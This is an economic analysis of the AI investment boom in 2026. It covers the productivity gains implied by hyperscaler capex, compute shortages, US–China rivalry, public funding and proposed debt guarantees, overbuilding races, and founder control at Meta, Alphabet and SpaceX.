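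Efficiency also affects how long servers stay useful. Better software can extend an old server's life by letting it do more paid work, while better chips can make the same server too expensive to run. Meta is counting on efficiency to help make Muse, its personal AI agent, profitable. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors Muse needs a great deal of computing now, and that the company expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold in the next year. Muse would then need fewer chips per user, so Meta must hope that usage grows enough to fill the data centres it is building.

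### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter asked what companies must believe about AI for their investment to make sense, rather than whether revenue justifies it.

The model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. The AI sector's output depends on its capital, such as chips and data centres, and on its productivity, or how much it can do with a given amount of capital. Companies keep adding capital until the last dollar earns just 40 cents a year, enough to cover 25 cents for replacing worn-out equipment and a 15-cent return to investors. When productivity doubles, the amount of capital worth owning also doubles.

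The five largest spenders, the four companies above and Oracle, spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their equipment, they owned about $620 billion of it. Their capex for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. In the model, this money has to replace old equipment in the first year, expand the stock to its new size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. If productivity has risen by a multiple *m*, then, in billions of dollars:

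155 + 620 × (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × *m* = 2,452

Solving this gives an *m* of about 2.7, so on this view the companies are behaving as if AI had made the sector 2.7 times as productive. A gain that large would by itself add about 5% to American GDP by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is much smaller: AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% in ten years.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further leaps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030. One more leap would raise the gain in GDP to about 20%, and two more would raise it to 58%. They chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, so the 20% and 58% figures do not come from the investment data.

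The multiple of 2.7 rests on several assumptions. The largest is 2027 capex, which Wachter and Wachter estimated at $1,090 billion because none of the companies had published a forecast. If spending stayed at the 2026 level of $755 billion, the multiple would be 2.4. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, it would be 2.3, and if it lasted three, about 3.0. The conclusion that the companies expect a very large gain holds in each case.

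A more serious objection is that managers may be wrong, or may each be right only if their rivals fail. Wachter and Wachter accept that the calculation shows what managers believe but cannot show that the leap has happened. If several companies build for a market that only one or two can win, their total spending will exceed what the market can support. To test this, they treated each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The multiple was 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, so even a company sure of winning would need a large leap.

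Spending could also understate how much a company expects from AI. A company with little competition invests less than the technology would justify, in order to keep prices high.

In the model, the five companies would own about $1.67 trillion of AI capital after the leap. The target return of 15% would be $250 billion a year in profit after depreciation. AWS and Google Cloud made combined operating profits of $28.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $116 billion a year at that rate. Azure, Oracle's cloud and the AI inside Meta's and Google's advertising would have to supply the rest.

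### Why the shortage looks real

Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He has an obvious reason to be optimistic, so prices and margins are better evidence.

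A company with too much capacity usually has to cut its prices to fill it, which shrinks its margins. AWS and Google Cloud have added a lot of capacity, yet their margins have widened. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term computing at higher cost in the third quarter, which was the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The purchase suggests that cheaper capacity was hard to find.

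Demand also seems to be spreading beyond the AI developers. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, and customers outside its five largest supplied 79% of its third-quarter revenue. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers who pay for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by usage grew more than 75% in the quarter. These customers can stop at any time, so their spending is a better sign of real use than company-wide subscriptions that may go unused.

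Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. So far that looks more like computer makers' growing orders for chips in the 1960s than like the market for expert systems, where many customers never bought again. But this is only one year of repeat purchases, and large companies can spend heavily on experiments.

### Why returns may still disappoint

A shortage today does not guarantee good returns on equipment that starts operating in 2028. The developers' revenue growth has already slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters and 47% between the second and third, and OpenAI's revenue has recently been flat. Some slowing is normal as a company gets bigger, but the commitments assume many more years of growth.

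Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases. About $448 billion of this falls due before 2031, an average of $105 billion a year, which is more than its current annualised revenue. Its customers have promised it $13.8 billion, about one sixty-fifth of what it has promised others. This ratio overstates the risk, because 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use without signing long contracts. But those customers can also leave without breaking a contract. Companies often use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them when a better one appears. The legal software firm Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

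Investors have also paid in advance for much of the expected growth. Before the share sale, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% left after the direct costs of serving customers. If less than 35% were left, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's valuation of $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading would require revenue of roughly $630 billion to $820 billion, eight to ten times its present annualised figure.

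The valuation has grown only slightly faster than sales, however. The $965 billion was 20.5 times the annualised revenue Anthropic stated in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and $1.75 trillion is about 22 times the October figure. Investors are paying about the same price for each dollar of revenue, but they need growth to continue from a far larger base.

AI could also weaken the older businesses that have paid for most of the capex. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%, and that some investors fear people are turning to AI instead. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after the results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June to help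 fund its data centres. The analyst Luke Lango argued that investors were reacting to a "how do we pay for it" problem and did not doubt the demand. If search growth keeps slowing, Alphabet will have to raise money from investors more often.

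## Does rivalry between states sustain AI investment?

Companies provide most of the money for AI investment in both the United States and China, so government spending driven by the two countries' rivalry covers only a small part of it. Governments can also support the investment by granting favours such as permits, loans or protection from foreign competitors, or by citing the rival as a reason to tolerate what companies do with their own money. These forms of support are harder to measure than public money, but they probably matter more in the United States.

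### American public money

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and for systems that link commanders across the armed services, according to the news site MeriTalk. Of that, $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal", computing equipment that the government would own rather than rent from cloud companies. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for the arsenal in 2027, so the larger figure probably includes later years or related programmes. The Pentagon also wants to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group, which works mainly on drones, from $225 million to $54.6 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

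Congress has not approved most of this money and may never do so. The arsenal depends on a $350 billion bill that would go through reconciliation, the procedure that has paid for Golden Dome so far. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes one part of the request that has no ordinary funding. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). After the midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that any reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option.

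The Senate is trying to save some of the programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the request into the ordinary budget, much of it for munitions, fighter jets and Golden Dome. The autonomous warfare group would get an extra $3 billion, a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted for it.

The war with Iran is also competing with AI for federal money, as Vietnam did with Apollo. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, mostly for defence, because the war had drained the accounts that pay for training, maintenance and most military software. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) points out that the request included no dedicated money for the AI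 software the president had just ordered. Lackey has an interest in the complaint because his company sells such software, but the omission is easy to check.

The Department of Energy's main AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which began in late 2025 and applies AI to scientific research. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts it at $5 billion, equal to two or three days' spending by the four biggest spenders on AI. The programme supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The October awards included $159 million for larger, second-phase projects, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Some of the money may not be new. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock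 One Year In*, writes that the programme's head, Darío Gil, has had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

### Chinese and Gulf public money

The Chinese state pays for a larger share. Goldman Sachs, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, says Chinese policymakers plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks, including data centres, between 2026 and 2030, an average of 400 billion yuan (about $60 billion) a year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that 13 large Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

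| Country | Public money | Amount ($bn) | Company capex, 2026 ($bn) | Public money as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon request for AI and command systems, 2027 | 58.5 | 730 | 8% |
| United States | Genesis Mission, if spent in one year | 5 | 730 | 0.7% |
| China | Planned computing networks, yearly average | 60 | 139 | 43% |

The Chinese ratio is approximate because some money may appear on both sides. Three of Rhodium's 13 companies are state-owned telephone operators, which are likely to build part of the network.

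Chinese officials also invest in young companies. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, found that central and local government funds had put $912 billion over a decade into strategic industries, of which AI is only one. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds for AI companies. But semiconductors receive the heaviest support, according to the German China-research institute MERICS (2025). Beijing wants Chinese firms to make advanced chips because the United States restricts sales of those chips to China.

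Gulf governments mostly invest in other countries' projects. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, among the first shareholders in Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In October 2025 MGX also joined a group that agreed to buy the developer Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. That price is less than three weeks of capital spending by the four American companies, and other investors supplied part of it. Gulf funds want a return and a place in the industry, so they could withdraw if either looked doubtful, even if the United States and China were still competing.

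### What favours are worth

Some of the most valuable government help for AI companies does not appear in any AI budget. A 2025 tax law lets American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profit in the year they start using it. At the 21% federal rate, a profitable company that installs $100 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $21 billion. Without the law, it would get the same deductions, but most would come in later years. The law also covers tractors and machine tools, so rivalry with China was not its main purpose, but it leaves AI companies with more cash while they are building.

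Trump also ordered faster federal permits for large data centres in July 2025, and the Department of Energy offered sites on its own land. Faster permits cost the Treasury little, but they could be worth more to a cloud company than a modest grant, because servers lose value every month they sit without a building.

Trade restrictions have mixed effects. American limits on chip exports hold back Chinese AI companies and so protect American ones, but they reduce Nvidia's sales. China's drive for self-reliance gives Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, but Chinese AI companies have been short of chips.

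### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some Americans want the government to compete directly in AI development. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, estimates what a government AI project might buy. It assumes that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's computers, and bring total investment to a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or of all NASA spending in the Apollo years. That would be $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's share and $244 billion at NASA's.

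Their calculation for the larger budget has five steps:

1. About 80% of the money, or $195 billion a year, goes on computing hardware.
2. Chips improve by 30% a year for the same price, so three years of buying provide about four times as much computing as the first year alone.
3. In 2025 a dollar of hardware performed about 22 billion operations a second, and a less precise form of arithmetic doubles that.
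4. In practice the chips achieve about 40% of their full speed.
5. Running all of them for 100 days gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

A second method, based on Nvidia's sales trend, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They thought this was about two years ahead of the existing trend. Training at that scale would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they expected chips to be the tighter limit.

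Private spending has since overtaken this plan's Apollo-sized budget. The four largest American companies will spend about $730 billion in 2026, three times as much. A national project would therefore add little unless it combined computers that rival companies now use separately. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

Critics could object that customers already use much of that equipment. If the government took it for one giant training run, cloud companies would lose revenue that helps pay for the next data centre. Extra public money might also mostly raise chip prices, a risk Berg and Ho acknowledged. They also warned that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut off the supply just when Washington most wanted the project.

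A giant training run may not be the best way to win, either. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to improving models in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold about a two-thousandth the size of Berg and Ho's projected run.

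### Would China's spending match America's?

China spends a much smaller share of its income on AI than the United States does. If rivalry set the level of spending, the country that was behind should be willing to spend at least as large a share as the leader. Rhodium estimates American data-centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026, or 2.5% of GDP. Chinese companies' investment of 932 billion yuan is about 0.64% of China's GDP of roughly 145 trillion yuan. Adding a full year of spending on the planned computing networks raises the share to only 0.9%. To match 2.5%, Chinese investment would have to reach about $540 billion, nearly four times the present figure.

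The gap is smaller in data-centre capacity, partly because data centres cost much less to build in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi count more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), which puts China at 43% of the American total. Goldman Sachs put it at 60% in mid-2025. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, so on the higher estimate China has almost as much capacity relative to its economy as the United States. But these counts include ordinary data centres, and a building full of older chips can do much less AI work than one full of the latest.

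American export controls are an obvious reason for China's lower spending. Rhodium found that Tencent's capex drifted down during 2025 because the company struggled to get chips. Growth in Chinese AI capex then rose from 33% in 2025 to an expected 103% in 2026, as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC supplied more chips and access to Nvidia's H200 became easier. The rivalry was just as intense in both years, so chip supply explains the change better than rivalry does.

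Money also limits Chinese AI investment. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's quarterly profit fell 75% while its capex rose 75%, before the company sold about $10.2 billion of new shares. Stan's (2026) *China’s AI financing gap* quotes the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models."

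That remark is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. Beijing could pay for DeepSeek's largest models if it thought national survival depended on them, but Rhodium expects even a more aggressive state programme to concentrate on chips. Chinese officials may have decided that chips are the bottleneck, in which case rivalry affects where public money goes but doesn't determine the total. The low Chinese share therefore counts against the idea that rivalry drives AI spending as a whole, though rivalry may still drive chip policy.

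### The contest in late 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX-owned xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that leaves companies to police themselves, though it mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing development of the most advanced AI, called it only "a start".

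TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* reports that the accord followed a run of safety failures and that Trump backed more data centres at the same time. Those failures might have led a government to restrict the companies, but rivalry probably made it easier not to, because any American restriction can be described as helping China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Kennedy, by contrast, had proposed going to the Moon with the Soviet Union once he felt less need to win alone.

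Appeals to rivalry don't persuade everyone. Trump also said China was behind Americans' anger about data centres, but people living near the sites disagreed, according to a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star. Residents who object to noise or electricity bills may not care who is ahead in AI. In the supersonic airliner debate, warnings about competition from Concorde did little to win over people who expected sonic booms.

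AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. Companies would need permission to install restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use them over the internet. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Chinese developers have won foreign users partly by publishing their models, so strict controls could lose them customers whose payments would help fund new data centres.

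The other dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. In talks with the Americans, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

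If the American official is right, rivalry becomes a weaker reason to spend more, because an American company might pay billions for a lead that a competitor could largely copy within months. Companies would then gain more from protecting their models than from building faster, which may be why the dispute has become so important to them.

### If the rivalry eased

If Washington and Beijing settled most of their differences next year, the Pentagon's AI arsenal would lose much of its justification, but Congress has not funded most of it anyway. The three largest cloud providers would still have customers paying them about $110 billion a quarter. Missile defence lost about a third of its budget after the Soviet Union collapsed because the Pentagon was its only buyer, whereas AI companies do not depend on a single buyer.

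Some companies would gain from better relations between the US and China. Nvidia could sell more chips in China, and Chinese cloud companies could build more if they could get those chips. But American developers might face stronger Chinese competition at home and would lose one of their best arguments against regulation. American capital spending could rise or fall overall.

An agreement to limit AI itself would have a more direct effect. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit as companies proved that their safeguards worked (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but objected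 that developers could manipulate the score. Using it would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and can improve its skills without improving its predictions.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue this when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The plan, which the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes independent checks and incident reporting but no ceiling on investment.

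Neither proposal would necessarily cut spending soon. Data centres also run existing models for customers, and a ceiling on new models would not stop companies from selling existing ones to more people. But investors are paying for years of future growth, some of which depends on models that do not exist yet, so a strict limit could hurt share prices and borrowing well before it reduced demand for computing. A limit among American companies alone would also be hard to keep if Chinese developers were catching up, and rivalry might sustain investment most strongly in that case.

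### Should the government stand behind the debt?

*No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from the political action committee The People United, says OpenAI's finance chief called for a federal backstop for data-centre debt, meaning a government promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. It also says the company asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a stake worth billions of dollars. The letter leaves out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

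A federal guarantee lowers a borrower's interest rate. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $100 billion, and lenders would charge 6.5% without a guarantee and 4.5% with one. The guarantee would save the developer $2 billion a year. If officials expect a 5% chance of default and recovery of half the money, the expected cost to the public is $2.5 billion. Under federal budget rules, Congress has to provide roughly that amount at the start, not the whole $100 billion, so a small appropriation can support a much larger guarantee. If the developer defaults and half the money is recovered, the public loses $50 billion.

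A guarantee would also be harder to withdraw than an annual appropriation, because Congress could refuse new guarantees but would have to honour those already signed.

Supporters of public help can argue that China helps its own companies, that the armed forces need computing on American soil, and that a sudden halt would damage banks and insurers. The Trump administration has shown more interest in taking stakes in the companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the idea in June, and Trump has called such stakes "a beautiful thing". A stake would at least give taxpayers a share of any profit, which an ordinary guarantee does not.

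Bailouts and government stakes have opponents on both the left and the right. Kyrylenko (2026), a conservative critic, objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that government ownership would concentrate power in Washington and make the government a shareholder in companies it is supposed to regulate. Sherer, writing for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, sees signs of a speculative bubble and urges officials to prepare now to refuse a rescue. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to bail the companies out.

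David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI companies because the country had at least five leading developers and others would replace one that failed. This is a good argument if a single company fails, but it would be much weaker if several failed together because they shared lenders, suppliers and customers.

A partial backstop for AI loans may already exist. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that the parent companies of private credit firms often own the life insurers that buy some of their AI loans. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. Other insurers finance those funds, and many states let those insurers recover part of the cost through lower taxes. The funds cap what each policyholder can receive and do not rescue the insurer's owners, but taxpayers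 could still end up paying for some bad AI loans without a vote in Congress.

Nvidia has taken on some of the risk that OpenAI's finance chief wanted the government to carry. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion of chip financing. The guarantee it gave in August for an Ohio campus was less than half as large. Nvidia would probably have to pay just when its own sales were falling, as with other circular financing.

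## Do prestige and the fear of falling behind sustain AI investment?

Fear of losing customers to a rival probably sustains a good deal of AI investment. Prestige probably sustains much less, although nobody can measure it well. Amazon and Microsoft account for more than half of the four biggest companies' spending, and neither has a founder with enough votes to pursue a private ambition against other shareholders' wishes.

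A government or company that spends for prestige accepts a lower return in order to be admired or seen as first. Prestige was a factor in Kennedy's choice of the Moon and in France's attachment to Concorde. Fear of falling behind is a financial motive. A cloud company that builds too little may lose customers who take all their other business with them, so a new data centre can make sense even if it earns little by itself.

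### Why two rivals may both build too much

Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, share a market that yields $20 billion a year in profit before the cost of new data centres. Building them costs a company $4 billion a year. If only one company builds, it gets $18 billion of the profit and the other gets $2 billion. If both build, or neither does, they split the profit evenly. The table shows what each company earns after paying for its data centres.

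| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: $10bn, B: $10bn | A: $2bn, B: $14bn |
| **A builds** | A: $14bn, B: $2bn | A: $6bn, B: $6bn |

If B holds back, A earns $14 billion by building and $10 billion by holding back. If B builds, A earns $6 billion by building and $2 billion by holding back. So A earns more by building in either case, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and earn $6 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

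The result holds only if building wins more profit than it costs. Here, building costs $4 billion and moves $8 billion in profit from one company to the other. If customers were loyal and building moved only $3 billion, neither company would build.

The waste also disappears if building makes the market larger. If the market's profit rose to $40 billion when both companies built, each would earn $16 billion, more than if both held back. The cloud companies say this is happening, and their results partly support them. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all grew by more than a third in a year, which they could not have done just by taking customers from one another.

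Rivals could also agree to hold back, but competition law generally forbids companies to restrict capacity together, and each would be tempted to cheat. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that race towards artificial general intelligence once the market passes a critical size, even though reaching it has a negative expected value. They find that commitment devices, which bind a company to a promise, can improve the outcome in some circumstances.

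A race may slow because one side is winning. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) cites a 2005 study of British firms by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found that rivals innovate most when they are level. When one pulls clearly ahead, the other stops trying and the leader relaxes. The table doesn't show this because it covers a single decision.

Losing may also cost less than the table implies, because a company whose own models fall behind can still rent its data centres to the leader, as long as the leader needs them. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and the social network X, and the unit containing them had revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). But Anthropic, a competitor, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than four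 times the unit's revenue.

### The BIS's case that companies over-commit

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* argues that companies may be spending so much on AI because they expect only a few firms with the best technology to dominate the market. Shortages of chips and electricity could make this worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies and are stuck with them if demand disappoints.

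*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, estimates how much firms overbuild. In his model, firms compete for a few dominant positions. Each firm's spending improves its own chances and worsens its rivals', but firms ignore the harm to their rivals, so they all spend too much. He fitted the model to company accounts and published deals and found that investment was about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. It was about three times that level where price cuts brought in fewer extra sales.

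At the lower ratio, about $240 billion of the four companies' $730 billion of capex in 2026 would be excessive, and at the higher ratio, about $490 billion. These figures are rough because the model does not describe a single year.

In the model, debt and circular financing add to the danger because they let firms commit earlier, and a firm in trouble may have to sell specialised equipment when few others want it. The BIS also tested a scenario in which AI was half as productive as expected and some financing disappeared. The more companies had committed, the smaller the sector's overall gain, which could become a loss.

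This shows how much a race would cost, but the model assumes there is one. Company accounts show how much a firm spent and borrowed, but not why. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026) quotes Rungcharoenkitkul himself as writing that demand for AI "could justify a substantial expansion in computational power". Companies that overbuild by his measure can also still make money, because he compares their spending with what would be best for everyone.

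The gains from winning are uncertain too. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicts "massive capital destruction" in the United States because cheap Chinese models could make AI models interchangeable. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, adds that 70% of Moonshot's usage comes from outside China. If Wood is right, the companies are competing for a dominant position that may not exist.

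*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI training like education. If rewards rise steeply with a model's ability, companies invest as much as they can afford, and most never recover the money.

### What executives say about spending too little

In September 2025, Meta's founder and CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater risk (Fortune, 2025). He worried about being unprepared if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, became possible within three years.

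His argument is that building too late would cost Meta more than building too early. If, for example, building too early would waste $200 billion and building too late would cost Meta $1 trillion in lost business, building early is the better bet when the chance of superintelligence arriving soon is more than one in six. But nobody can check the $1 trillion figure, and a large enough guess would justify almost any spending.

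Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made the same case in 2024, saying that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". His other, more practical reason was that data centres last a long time and have many uses, so spare ones would not go to waste. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said in October 2026 that a company has to invest early because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Asked what winning would look like, she talked about deploying AI responsibly and did not mention being ranked first.

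Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects similar remarks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in December 2025 that competition with other companies, and with authoritarian countries, created "a lot of pressure to push things". In September 2026 Sam Altman said he was worried about the world's computing plans but not OpenAI's. His view is what one would expect in Rungcharoenkitkul's race, where every company can think its own plan sensible while the total is too large.

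Zuckerberg is the clearest example of an executive who treats far more capable AI as a goal in itself. In an August 2026 essay, he defended Meta's spending as the way to "give every person the ability to direct" superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026). By contrast, Fitzgerald found that nobody mentioned superintelligence on Amazon's or Alphabet's earnings call in October. But earnings calls are weak evidence about motives, because executives talk to investors about returns whatever else they want.

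### Votes and cash

Founders can act on beliefs like Zuckerberg's if other shareholders cannot outvote them. Some companies issue shares with ten votes each to insiders and shares with one vote, or none, to the public.

| Company | Who controls it | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 61% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% |
| SpaceX, before its share sale | Elon Musk | 85.1% |

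Zuckerberg has only about 13% of the economic interest in Meta, according to *Pre-declaration* (2026), a statement by the British pension investor Railpen. The figure for Musk comes from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

Other shareholders object to this arrangement but cannot change it. Barchart reported that a proposal for one vote per share received about 26% support at Meta's 2026 meeting. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. A similar proposal at Alphabet received 31%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates that support was 96% excluding the ten-vote shares.

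Founders' control matters less when their company runs short of money. In 2025 Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion and it spent $91.4 billion on capex, so Page and Brin didn't need anyone else's approval. By the end of June 2026 Alphabet's long-term debt was about $98 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $7.72 billion of capex on AI, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted less than six months without new money. Musk had enough votes to overrule every other shareholder, but SpaceX still needed investors who were willing to buy its new shares.

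### Sovereign AI

Governments can also spend on AI for prestige. Sovereign AI usually means computing, models or data that a country controls itself. Countries also want it for security and independence from American suppliers, so prestige is rarely the only motive. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) models how governments that judge their AI against an adversary's can end up in an arms race where each side also tries to hold the other back.

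Most customers for two of the best-known projects are companies. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati firm G42 and several American suppliers announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that they planned to expand to one gigawatt, less than 2% of American data-centre capacity. G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would run it, so the UAE would host the computing while an American company supplied the models.

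In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea would install more than 260,000 of its chips. About 50,000 were for the government, and the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. At the rate Jassy described in October, one chip every 14 seconds, Amazon would install that many in about six weeks, though chips differ in power.

Projects of this size are too small to sustain the AI boom. The Korean project depends mainly on whether manufacturers find the chips useful, though national pride may have helped Nvidia sell them.

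### Telling prestige from expected profit

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive. By its test, the spending pays off if each year's AI revenue covers depreciation, running costs and the return that investors require. If those totaled $45 billion a year and AI revenue were $38 billion, the investment would fall $7 billion short.

The investment may still be sensible. If the company would otherwise have lost $8 billion a year in profit from existing customers, it was right to build. If it would have lost only $2 billion, the remaining $5 billion needs another explanation, such as prestige, a mistake or a hope of much higher revenue later. Companies do not publish what they think they would lose, so outsiders cannot finish this calculation.

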